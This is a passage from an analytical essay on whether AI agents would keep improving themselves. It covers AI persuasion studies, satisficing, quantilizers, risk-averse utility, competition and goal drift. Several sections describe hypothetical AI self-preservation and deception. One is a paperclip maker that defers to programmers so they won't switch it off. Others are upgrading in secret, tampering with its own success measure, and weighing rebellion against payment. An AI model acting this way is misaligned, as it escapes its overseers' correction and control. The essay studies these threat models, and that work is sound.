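An agent that plans needs conditional forecasts, which are harder to make. Before the planner sends a van over a bridge, it has to predict what will happen if it does and if it doesn't. AI was significantly worse at these forecasts about a year ago, and the experts Alexander consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought it was still behind the best people. Success at predicting elections may therefore overstate how well an AI can choose what to do.

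### Persuading people

AI has clearly been more persuasive than the people it competed against. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

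The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals they expected to argue best and averaged eight hours of paid research. Afterwards, 43 of them used a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions to practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The table shows the average change in agreement, in points above the control group, and how much further the AI moved people.

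| Persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament for the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The final lead comes from the coaching experiment alone. Before coaching, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points, measured the same way within their own experiment. The highest estimated effect for any individual was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

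When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as little and as slowly as the human debaters, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The restricted AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive a group was, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

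So the experiment found room to surpass the best humans in capability, which includes speed, but no clear room to surpass them in intelligence. At the same speed and length, the AI argued about as well as a coached champion. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed matters little outside a few tasks, because speed seems to have accounted for the AI's whole advantage even in a friendly chat about policy. Better arguments may still be possible, since the restricted AI was only as good as current models, and a more intelligent one might do more with 50 words.

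Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing their mind about a policy in a survey. The fourth experiment came closer to testing the prediction, because participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often donate to charity willingly. Their prediction is still largely untested, although it's now harder to believe that people were close to the limit of persuasion in general.

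There are also signs that persuasion has limits. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among participants who were relatively opposed to a proposal at the start and 3.7 among those who were relatively favourable, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. An agent that wanted a lasting change of mind would therefore have gained much less than one that needed a vote the next day.

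Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain could make people hard to manipulate precisely over long periods. These results are compatible with that, because an AI can move a crowd by 13 points on average without predicting what any one person will do, just as a forecaster can correctly predict a rainy March without knowing which days will be wet.

### Mathematics and software

Most of the limits that Amodei lists don't apply to mathematics. Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow, and most proofs require no new data. A proof of an open problem also clearly goes beyond the best human solution, since there was none before. The Preseen collaborator had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but dropped this objection because the models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. Such proofs show that there is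 room to improve on the best human solutions, but not how much, because some problems may have no proof that anyone could find, and nobody can tell in advance which ones those are.

Software has fewer physical limits than biology, but it still depends on people. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a matching rise in downloads. One explanation is that projects are also limited by how quickly people can decide what to build, check that it works and find users. The delivery planner would face a similar limit if it could plan three times as many rounds but had the same number of vans.

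The study measures how much people produce with AI, so it can't show how good the best possible software would be. But it warns against assuming that more output brings an equal gain in value. An agent could become vastly better at one step of a job while the job as a whole improved only a little.

### What differences between people can tell us

We might learn how useful greater intelligence is by comparing people of different abilities. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow have led for decades, follows people who did exceptionally well on reasoning tests at about age 13. Even within the top 1 percent, those with the highest scores later earned more doctorates and patents, and published more research, than those with the lowest. For this kind of work, greater ability seems to continue to help well beyond the level that most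 people reach.

Incomes seem to follow a different pattern. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory cognitive test for military service. Men with higher wages generally had higher scores, but above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

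The two findings are compatible. The Swedish study measures how able the highest earners are, rather than how much the most able people earn. If wages depend on luck and family connections as well as ability, the highest earners will include many people who were unusually lucky. Very able people may also choose work that pays less, such as research, and a wage is a poor measure of how good someone's solutions are.

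We can't learn much from either study about an agent that goes beyond the human range. Everyone in them had a human brain and thought at roughly human speed. None of them could read a thousand reports in a morning or make copies of themselves to work on several problems at once. The persuasion experiments show how misleading the human range can be. The AI reached almost 14 points, but someone who had seen only the human results might have concluded that persuasion levels off at around 10, because the debaters gained only about a point from coaching, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

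### Headroom by field

The table gives a rough judgment for each field. "Unknown" means that the evidence fits both a small gap and a large one.

| Field | Headroom above the best people | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact long-range prediction of chaotic systems | Small | Each extra step needs much finer measurement |
| Forecasting world events | Unknown in accuracy, large in speed and price | Chance, and information nobody has |
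| Persuasion by text | Moderate, mostly from speed | People's attention, and effects that fade |
| Mathematics | Probably large | Whether a proof exists and anyone can find it |
| Software | Large in the amount of code, unknown in usefulness | Testing, choosing what to build, demand |
| Biology and medicine | Probably large, but slow to reach | Experiments, data and clinical trials |
| Open-ended practical work, such as running a delivery service | Unknown | Laws, other people and strategies nobody has tried |

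The prospects of a planner that matches the best human planners could therefore depend heavily on which problems it still can't solve. More intelligence might let it solve an unsolved scheduling puzzle overnight. But keeping a new vaccine stable in summer heat might take a cleverer idea and then two summers of tests to find out whether the idea works.

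## Would an agent with limited goals stop improving itself?

An agent has reason to look for better solutions only if it wants them. A delivery planner might accept good solutions to 95 kinds of problem, even if a cleverer planner could solve 99. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. A satisficer looks for an outcome that is good enough, whereas a maximizer looks for the best one.

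According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), satisficing is more than a way to approximate the best option with less effort. A satisficer's behaviour changes once it is within a range of acceptable outcomes, whereas a maximizer chooses in the same way whether or not it has reached its target.

Agents can settle for "good enough" for different reasons. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents that satisfice because they have too little information, time or computing power to find the best plan. If the delivery planner accepts a decent route only because the van leaves in a minute, it could use a faster computer to find a better one. The computer would be no use to it if it accepts the route because it doesn't value a shorter one. The planner has a limited goal only in the second case, but nobody could tell which case applies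 from the routes it chooses today.

A limited goal can also be out of reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* shows that an agent's exploration doesn't settle down if its satisfaction level is too high. A planner that is satisfied only when it can solve 97 kinds of problem, but can solve only 95, has as much reason to keep looking for improvements as a maximizer does. If it raises its target every time it succeeds, it will never be satisfied for long.

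### Utility that can't rise past a ceiling

We can also limit a goal by capping the utility function. The simplest cap is a cut-off. If the planner values each parcel delivered on time up to 1,000 a day, but none beyond that, a day with 1,200 is worth the same to it as a day with 1,000.

Utility can also approach a ceiling without ever reaching it. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to value resources roughly like this:

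u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. In the main example, α is 0.01. An agent with $500 then has a utility of about 0.993, and no amount of extra wealth could raise that by more than 0.007. If an upgrade would make the agent extremely rich but might leave it with nothing, it should accept only if the chance of losing everything is below about 0.7 percent.

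This agent is cautious but not necessarily idle, since it still prefers $501 to $500. Forethought points out that diminishing utility determines which gambles an agent will take, not how hard it will work. People often work less for an extra dollar once they are rich, because they also care about the effort. An agent that doesn't care about effort could pursue its thousandth dollar as energetically as its tenth. Likewise, a planner that has almost everything it wants might still pursue every safe upgrade if it has nothing better to do.

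A ceiling does stop a goal from outweighing everything else. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for cases where an agent values some goal so highly that the amount it could achieve would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. Suppose all the parcels the planner could ever deliver are together worth at most 1 to it, and a serious accident counts as −10. No number of punctual parcels could make up for an accident that was sure to happen. But the planner might still accept a small risk of one. It should accept an upgrade worth 0.05 if that adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of an accident.

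It isn't clear how precisely developers can give an AI preferences like these. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to behave like a written character who is risk-averse, with α at 0.01. Such an agent prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but prefers a 75 percent chance of $600 to a sure $5. When the researchers changed how they presented the gambles, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time. Versions trained directly on sample gambles did so 46 to 57 percent of the time. On the two Gemma models, training on sample gambles worked as well or better.

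The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested for the exact degree of risk aversion, and all four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which nobody had intended. The money was imaginary, so we can't be sure how any of these models would respond to a real chance to gain resources.

### The agent that wants 32 paperclips

Bostrom argues that even a very modest goal might not make an agent stop. Suppose an agent wants to make 32 paperclips and has just made them. It can't be completely certain that there are 32 or that they all meet the specifications, so it could use more resources to check, and then check again. Each test would help much less than the one before, but the agent would keep testing and acquiring resources for the tests as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

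The same argument applies to greater intelligence if a better mind would make fewer mistakes. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the agent is 99 percent sure that it has succeeded. An upgrade that halves the chance of failure raises its expected utility from 0.99 to 0.995, a gain of 0.005. If the upgrade costs the agent more than 0.005, it should stop. If every further upgrade also halves the chance of failure, the nth one gains

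0.01 / 2ⁿ

so the gains are 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125, 0.000625 and so on. All the upgrades together can never gain the agent more than 0.01. If each one costs 0.001, the agent should buy three and refuse the fourth.

An agent has a reason to stop improving itself only if further improvement would set back something it cares about. An agent that wants only paperclips doesn't mind using up a city's electricity, because it has no other use for it. Bostrom therefore limits his claim to cases with "no relevant cost to the agent". A risk of failure would count as a relevant cost. If each upgrade had a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the paperclips, the agent should stop after six. A deadline would count too, as it does for Gallow's robot that has to fetch milk as soon as possible. The designers could also write the utility function so that the agent loses a little utility for any resources it uses.

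Bostrom expects the cost of acquiring resources to keep falling as technology improves, so an agent might keep improving itself indefinitely even though its returns fall steeply. That depends on whether costs or returns fall faster. Suppose the first upgrade costs 0.002, and the gains halve each time as before. If each upgrade costs 90 percent as much as the previous one, the agent should stop after two. If each costs only 40 percent as much, every upgrade is worthwhile, however small the gain. Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop the agent either because, as Bostrom points out, an impatient agent gives less weight to distant costs as well as distant benefits.

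He makes a similar argument about goals that are limited in space. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from the rest of the cosmos to build defences for the planet and computers to work out better uses for it.

These arguments show that an agent with a limited goal can still seek many resources. They are less convincing as evidence that it would seek more intelligence. Counting 32 paperclips is easy, and a second camera might reduce the chance of a mistake as much as a better mind would, with less risk of breaking anything.

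### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

The 32-paperclip agent is a maximizer with a limited utility function, so it keeps checking to make its chance of success as high as possible. A satisficer that considered a 99 percent chance good enough would not need to check again.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this kind of contentment may not last. If a satisficer can rewrite its own code, it has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximizer with the same utility function U. In general,

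E(U, given a maximizer of U) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer of U)

where E is the expected value. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier way to succeed. It would then have all of a maximizer's reasons for improving itself.

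A reader called BruceyB gave an example of a satisficer that would turn itself into a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer on a game show, wants an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she can turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9 because they meet her target. Before the toss she therefore expects only 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would turn down the 9 to get 10, and so would expect 9 before the toss, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer.

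Another reader objected that the example depends on two different meanings of "satisficer". If Sally's utility function puts no value on a tenth paperclip, then 10 paperclips are worth no more to her than 9. Both strategies are worth 8.5, and she gains nothing by changing. What matters is whether the limit applies to the average or to each outcome:

min(E[paperclips], 9) or E[min(paperclips, 9)]

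An agent that limits the average number of paperclips it aims for would be satisfied with a one in a billion chance of 10 billion paperclips, because that averages 10, but an agent that limits how much it values each outcome would consider the same gamble almost worthless. Armstrong accepts that the second agent has no need to become a maximizer, but only because it already maximizes a utility function with a ceiling. It may behave like the agent with 32 paperclips.

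Armstrong's argument is strongest for a satisficer that falls short of its target. But the delivery planner may already meet its target by repeating what it did the day before. Becoming a maximizer would also meet the target, and Armstrong's definition doesn't settle which the planner would choose. As one of his readers complained, a satisficer isn't well defined until we specify what it does when several options are good enough.

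Also requiring the agent never to let its expected utility fall below the target might make things worse. Armstrong thinks the agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because its expected utility can't fall if it never learns anything new. A planner with this rule might stop reading customers' complaints.

A satisficer could also build a maximizer to do the work instead of improving itself. The maximizer might then keep improving itself long after the satisficer had everything it wanted.

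### Picking at random from the good-enough options

One way to complete the definition is to let the satisficer choose at random from all the options that meet its target. Alexander Turner argues that such an agent, like an optimal one, tends to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that even an agent that isn't optimal tends to seek power if its decisions are retargetable, which means roughly that we can redirect it towards different outcomes by changing its goal.

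In the earlier choice between a door with one room behind it and a door with three, a maximizer goes through the second door in 18 of the 24 arrangements, or 75 percent. A satisficer that accepts either of the two best rooms, and picks between them at random, also chooses the second door 75 percent of the time. In 12 arrangements, both acceptable rooms are behind the second door, so it always goes there. In the other 12, there is one acceptable room behind each door, so it goes there half the time. The figure is still 75 percent if it accepts any of the four rooms and picks one at random.

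If an agent picks at random from whatever meets its standards, lowering those standards doesn't reduce its tendency to keep its options open. But this result concerns averages over many possible goals. Thorstad expects many of his objections to the original theorem to apply to later theorems based on the same model.

Choosing at random is also a substantial assumption. The delivery planner might instead consider alternatives only when its present plan isn't good enough. It would then have no tendency to seek upgrades while things were going well. It would stop because it preferred its present plan, not just because its goal was limited.

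### Optimizing less hard

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different rule for choosing among good options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her design, the quantilizer, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human would be likely to take in its position. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top few percent, and picks one of those at random.

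If the quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the distribution, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. This gives a bound on the expected harm:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the original distribution

Harm here means any bad effect the utility function leaves out, and it can't be negative. MIRI explains that a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent can cause, on average, at most ten times as much harm as following the distribution, and one that picks from the top 1 percent at most a hundred times as much. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

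Suppose human dispatchers in the planner's position would replace their own route-finding software in one decision out of 10,000. A planner that picks from the top 10 percent of the dispatchers' actions would replace the software in at most one decision out of 1,000, however useful the replacement seemed, while a maximizer might replace it at the first opportunity.

Taylor's quantilizer also addresses the worry that a limited agent would build a maximizer. Although building one may be an excellent way to satisfice, a quantilizer will rarely do so if people rarely would.

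The guarantee depends on the distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, but the paper asks where trusted distributions come from. If the dispatchers constantly install new software, the planner can too. If the distribution treats every plan as equally likely, the quantilizer picks at random from a set of good plans, and Turner's argument applies again.

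Repetition can also weaken the guarantee. If the planner has a one in 1,000 chance of rewriting itself at each decision, it has about a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 decisions. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers perform badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

An agent that wants the best outcome may also have a reason to optimize less hard. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies AI models that control robots by generating several actions and choosing the one with the highest predicted score. The more actions such a model generates, the more likely it is to choose one whose predicted score is too high. In language models, choosing among several high-scoring candidates rather than always taking the top one has reduced a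 similar problem.

The delivery planner could have this problem even if all its candidate plans were equally good. Suppose its estimates contain random, normally distributed errors. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2. Searching a hundred times as many plans would make the result fall further short of its estimate without making it any better. The planner would gain more from better estimates than from a longer search.

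### When rivals are improving too

An agent may solve all the problems it was given and still lose to a rival that solves them better. In that case, its goal isn't limited, even if its task is. For example, a city might have two firms compete for each week's deliveries and give the work to the one with the better plan.

Chess ratings show how much an improvement is worth in a contest. In the Elo system, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

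1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64 percent, and a lead of 400 gives about 91 percent. The table shows what a player would gain from another 100 points, starting from different leads, if the opponent didn't improve.

| Lead now | Expected score now | With 100 more points | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 9.1% | 15.1% | 6.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 64.0% | 14.0 |
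| 400 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 3.8 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 0.4 |

An agent far ahead of its rivals has little reason to improve, as long as they don't improve either. An agent has the most reason to improve when its rival is equally good, even if both are superb. If both gain 100 rating points, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the expected score.

Rivals can therefore both pay to improve and gain no advantage over each other. Suppose two equally good planners can each buy an upgrade worth 100 points, at a price equal to 5 percentage points of expected score. If the rival doesn't upgrade, a planner's expected score is 50% without the upgrade and 59% with it, after subtracting the price. If the rival does upgrade, those figures are 36% and 45%. Each planner does better by upgrading whatever the other does, so both upgrade and get 45% instead of 50%. The city may still benefit if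 the planners have become better at delivering parcels and not just at winning contracts.

Even a planner that doesn't care about winning may have to compete, because it can't deliver anything if the city replaces it.

Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence without rivals could have reason to seek more resources, because resources are useful for almost any goal. It could use them to run faster and for longer, create more lives, or build backups. People accumulate much of their wealth for social reasons, such as status, friends and influence, but he considers it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a superintelligence outside any competitive society would be content with modest resources. He allows that some present-day reasons for developing technology would disappear, including the pressure of unwanted arms races.

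Competition doesn't always make an agent expand, either. Bostrom thinks agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to invest in acquiring more resources. In the chess example, if the upgrade sets the planner back more than 14 percentage points, the planner does better without it, whatever its rival does.

### When greater capability drives others away

The chess formula does not account for opponents refusing to play a stronger player, as they can in most of life. Armstrong makes an exception to his argument for cases where other agents penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer. One of his readers suggests that a satisficer might not try to take over the world, because others would oppose it, and might instead make modest demands that they would be more likely to grant.

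The delivery planner could lose trust in a more ordinary way. Suppose a hospital has inspected the planner's software and gives it work worth 20. An upgrade would add 2 to the value of the planner's other deliveries, but the hospital might not trust the new version. If the hospital is more than 10 percent likely to take its work elsewhere, the planner should refuse the upgrade, even if the upgrade is free and works perfectly.

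Upgrades can also make promises less credible. Bostrom observes that an agent may miss out on good deals if others can't trust it to keep its side. It might therefore adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify this. If it later rewrites itself, they may have to verify it again, and a more complicated mind may be harder to check. Others may also refuse to accept promises from an agent that has become clever enough to find loopholes in them. But Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their own goals flexibly and openly could use this ability to enforce deals. The two planners might escape the arms race this way, if each could prove that it would upgrade only if the other did.

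Greater capability can even make a deal impossible. Forethought proposes paying misaligned AIs to cooperate instead of trying to seize power. Suppose an AI with an α of 0.01 would get almost unlimited wealth from a successful rebellion and nothing from a failed one, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that people would pay it as promised. If it thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, a payment of about $81 is enough to make it cooperate. If it becomes more capable and that chance rises to 80 percent, the payment has to be about $220. Above 90 percent, no payment is enough. People who know this have a reason to restrict the AI before it becomes that capable, so an AI that wanted the payments might do better to stay weaker.

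These reasons apply only to upgrades that others can see and dislike. The agent's partners may welcome an upgrade, as a hospital would if it meant fewer spoiled vaccines. An agent might also try to improve in secret, but it would risk losing even more trust if anyone found out.

### When the planner can stop

A limited goal removes the delivery planner's reason to improve itself only if certain conditions hold. The table compares several planners that each reliably solve 95 out of 100 kinds of problem. None of them has intelligence as a goal in itself.

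| What the planner wants | Does it still have a reason to improve? |
|---|---|
| At least 95 solved, keeping its present plan if that is good enough | No |
| At least 95 solved, picking at random from all acceptable plans | No, but it may upgrade anyway |
| At least 97 solved | Yes, if an upgrade might help it reach 97 |
| The highest possible chance of keeping 95 solved, at any price | Yes, as long as an upgrade makes failure less likely overall |
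| A high chance of keeping 95 solved, balanced against the resources used | Only until the next upgrade costs more than it gains |
| More of the city's contracts than its rival | Yes, unless the lead is secure or upgrades cost too much |

Even the planner in the top row can't always stay as it is. If roadworks and new regulations make two of its solutions useless every year, it will fall below its target unless it finds two more. It might manage this with its existing intelligence and an up-to-date map. But if the new problems are harder than the old ones, it may have to become more capable just to keep solving 95.

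## Would an agent risk its own goals by improving itself?

An upgrade that makes the delivery planner better at solving problems could also unintentionally change its goals, which is called goal drift. Suppose the planner retrains itself on ten years of records and learns to minimize complaints. It might then stop serving streets where people complain a lot. The old planner's goal was to deliver parcels on time, so it would have rejected the upgrade if it had predicted this.

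### Why an agent would keep its goals

Bostrom's list of things that help with almost any goal includes "goal-content integrity", which means keeping one's final goals intact. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain it with an agent that makes paperclips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks. The agent can judge the switch only by how many paperclips would result. Switching would result in fewer, so it keeps its goal. Even Gallow's agents with random desires showed a bias towards keeping those desires.

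An agent can have reason to protect its goals without being attached to them. The planner protects its goal of delivering parcels on time only because a future planner with the same goal will deliver more of them on time. Bostrom lists both goal preservation and cognitive enhancement as instrumental goals, but they can conflict, because an agent that rewrites its mind may also rewrite the part that holds its goals.

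The argument is weaker for an agent whose goals aren't settled. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with conflicting drives to resolve the conflict using whatever other drives it has, and perhaps to decide it would rather have different goals. They also describe drug addiction as, in some sense, a spiral of changes people make to themselves, so people clearly don't always protect what they currently want.

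### When an agent would change its goals on purpose

According to Miller and colleagues, a rational agent should change its utility function exactly when it expects the change to produce better results by its current one. As Bostrom also suggested, an agent might do this to make its promises credible. Suppose an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. She can see that it will gain nothing by rewarding her afterwards, so she doesn't bother being nice. But if she sees the AI rewrite itself so that it strongly prefers to keep the promise, she can trust it, and both of them do better. The same kind of change makes threats believable.

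A good reputation might be enough for Alice to trust the AI if they deal with each other many times. But an AI that can rewrite itself could break a promise and then modify itself to win back people's trust. It therefore has less to lose by cheating, and Alice has less reason to rely on its reputation.

Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than all others to keep its goals, and an agent with a few powerful neighbours to change them somewhat. If many equally powerful agents compete to survive, Miller and colleagues expect each to give up nearly all of its original goals and end up with almost the same utility function as the others. They regard this as a counterexample to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis that is supposed to hold in every environment, but it doesn't contradict the weaker claim that each combination of intelligence and goals is possible in some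 environment.

They also tell a story about a paperclip maker that gives weight to its programmers' wishes so that they won't switch it off. Years later it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It searches its own code for anything its earlier self might have hidden to change it back. An agent would protect its new goals as carefully as its old ones, so a mistaken change could be permanent.

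### The AI's own alignment problem

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable AI as people do. He takes three premises from the usual argument that AI is dangerous to humans: the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, and the claim that alignment is hard. None of these depends on whether a person or an AI builds the new system. Two online posts, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* and *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM*, make much the same point ("FOOM" is slang for a runaway increase in AI capability).

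Salib starts with an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, which builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The new AI begins to dismantle the first one's hardware and destroys the first AI when it tries to resist. Giving the new AI the same goal doesn't help if that goal is "make as many paperclips as I can", because the new AI then aims to make the paperclips itself and becomes a stronger competitor. Salib expects goals of this kind to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. The problem disappears if both AIs have the goal that as many paperclips as possible are made, whoever makes them.

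The AI could instead retrain itself, or have its successor trained, on the same objective function, the formula that scores a system during training. This can fail because a system may learn to want something that only happened to coincide with high scores. In an experiment Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It seems to have learned to value keys at least as much as chests.

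Suppose the paperclip AI has learned to value bending metal. Its successor discovers that casting is more efficient, earns high scores for it, and learns to value casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI never wanted paperclips for their own sake, so by its own standards the upgrade has failed. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its real goal among billions of parameters and transfer that goal to its successor. People can't yet do that for the AIs they build, and Salib sees no reason it should be much easier for an AI.

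The experiment shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not how often this would happen in a highly capable agent. Salib thinks it would be the normal result. Many goals correlate with the rewarded one during training, and some of them are easier to plan by. For example, people plan their mornings around breakfast rather than how many descendants they will have.

### Which ability comes first

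An AI will refrain from improving itself only if it recognises the risk to its goals and can't yet remove it. Salib therefore considers the order in which an AI gains the abilities to improve itself, recognise the risk, and align an improved version with its goals.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself for a while, then stops until it can align a successor |
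| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without stopping |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can |

Salib considers the third order the most likely. To recognise the risk, an AI needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be able to do frontier machine learning research. Aligning the result is harder still, because there are probably many more ways to build a capable AI with the wrong goals than with the right ones. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

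If alignment turned out easier than self-improvement, an AI could improve itself freely. But people can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too. Salib considers this good news for humanity.

Salib's ranking of the three abilities is plausible, but an AI that recognises a risk may not act on it. He reports that GPT-4 could explain the argument about AIs endangering other AIs. An AI might explain that argument when asked, yet never think of it while improving training code. Companies already use AI systems to help build AI, so this is a practical concern. People aren't reliably cautious either. As Salib points out, most people can understand the risk, yet companies continue to build more capable AI, perhaps because each expects its competitors to do so anyway.

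### How much risk is worth taking

Salib describes a reason to refuse upgrades but doesn't calculate how strong it is. Suppose an agent now achieves V, would achieve V′ after an upgrade that left its goals intact, and would get nothing if its goals drifted. If the probability of drift is p, it should accept only if

(1 − p)V′ > V, or p < 1 − V/V′

The earlier calculation for an upgrade that might fail also applies when the failure is drift. An agent that would go from 0.95 to 0.99 can again accept only about a 4 percent chance of drift, whereas one that would go from 0.50 to 0.90 can accept about 44 percent. So if both face the same risk, the agent that already gets most of what it wants has much less reason to take it.

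As before, solving the delivery planner's last five problems could raise the value it achieves from 95 to 100 or, if those problems matter much more than the rest, from 95 to 595. It can accept up to a 5 percent chance of goal drift in the first case and 84 percent in the second.

The limit also depends on how bad drift would be. If a drifted agent would still achieve D by the old standard, the condition becomes

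p < (V′ − V) / (V′ − D)

Suppose improving itself would take the planner from 0.95 to 0.99. If drift would make it favor short routes slightly too much, so that it still achieved 0.90, it could accept up to a 44 percent chance of drift. If drift would make it actively obstruct deliveries, so that D was −1, the limit would be 2 percent.

Small risks also add up over many upgrades. Suppose the best possible result is worth 1, and each upgrade has a 1 percent chance of changing the agent's goals and leaving it with nothing. An agent already at 0.95 should never plan more than five such upgrades, however good they are, because after six it would have only a 94 percent chance of keeping its goals, and so an expected result of at most about 0.94. An agent at 0.50 could plan up to 68.

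### Upgrades that leave goals alone

Many upgrades don't change an agent's goals. The planner could get a faster processor, more memory or a better map, just as a person can use a calculator and still want the same things. Salib agrees that better hardware is a "relatively limited and low-risk" improvement, but he notes that an AI might need to build a chip factory to get it, and people would probably notice. He also warns that speed alone might change an agent's priorities. A simulated human brain running very fast would find the outside world extremely slow and would approach its problems differently.

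But an agent can behave differently without having different final goals. A planner with a faster processor might replan every second instead of every hour and still have the same goals. The risk is greater if the planner keeps learning as it works, because running 100 times as fast could give it a year's worth of experience in less than four days, and its goals might drift as much in that time as they otherwise would in a year.

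An agent could also make copies of itself to share the work. Salib replies that copies with self-centred goals would compete, and that large groups often behave in ways their members don't want, as companies and governments do. An agent could reduce this danger by making each copy delete itself after finishing its task.

Backups give limited protection, because a planner whose goals drift during an upgrade will have no reason to restore the old version. Someone else has to control the backup, or the old planner has to keep running and test the new one before handing over control. Tests can also miss drift, just as the AI that collected keys would have passed any test in a world where keys were scarce.

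Simple goals should be easier to preserve, especially if they are stored separately from the rest of the agent. If the planner uses a short formula for late parcels to score plans and a separate program to search for good ones, it can replace the search program and keep the formula. Salib notes that his claim about goals being hidden among billions of parameters applies to current machine learning, not to every possible AI.

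Even then, a better search might find a way to score well without delivering anything, such as changing the clock that records arrival times. Miller and colleagues think an agent that tampers with its own measure of success must have wanted a high reading all along. On their view, the planner's goal would be the same as before, and its designers were wrong about what it was. The people waiting for their parcels would be no better off, but the planner would have no reason of its own to avoid the upgrade.

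A capable agent might also solve the alignment problem for itself by making the safest upgrades first and using its improved abilities to check the riskier ones. An agent at 0.95 that has reduced the chance of drift to 1 percent should accept an upgrade to 0.99, while an agent at 0.50 with a 60 percent chance of drift should refuse an upgrade to 0.90. So an agent that already does well can tolerate less risk of drift but may also face less of it. The delivery planner can't count on this, because skill at planning routes doesn't imply skill at checking whether an upgrade would change its goals.

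### Rivals and careless agents

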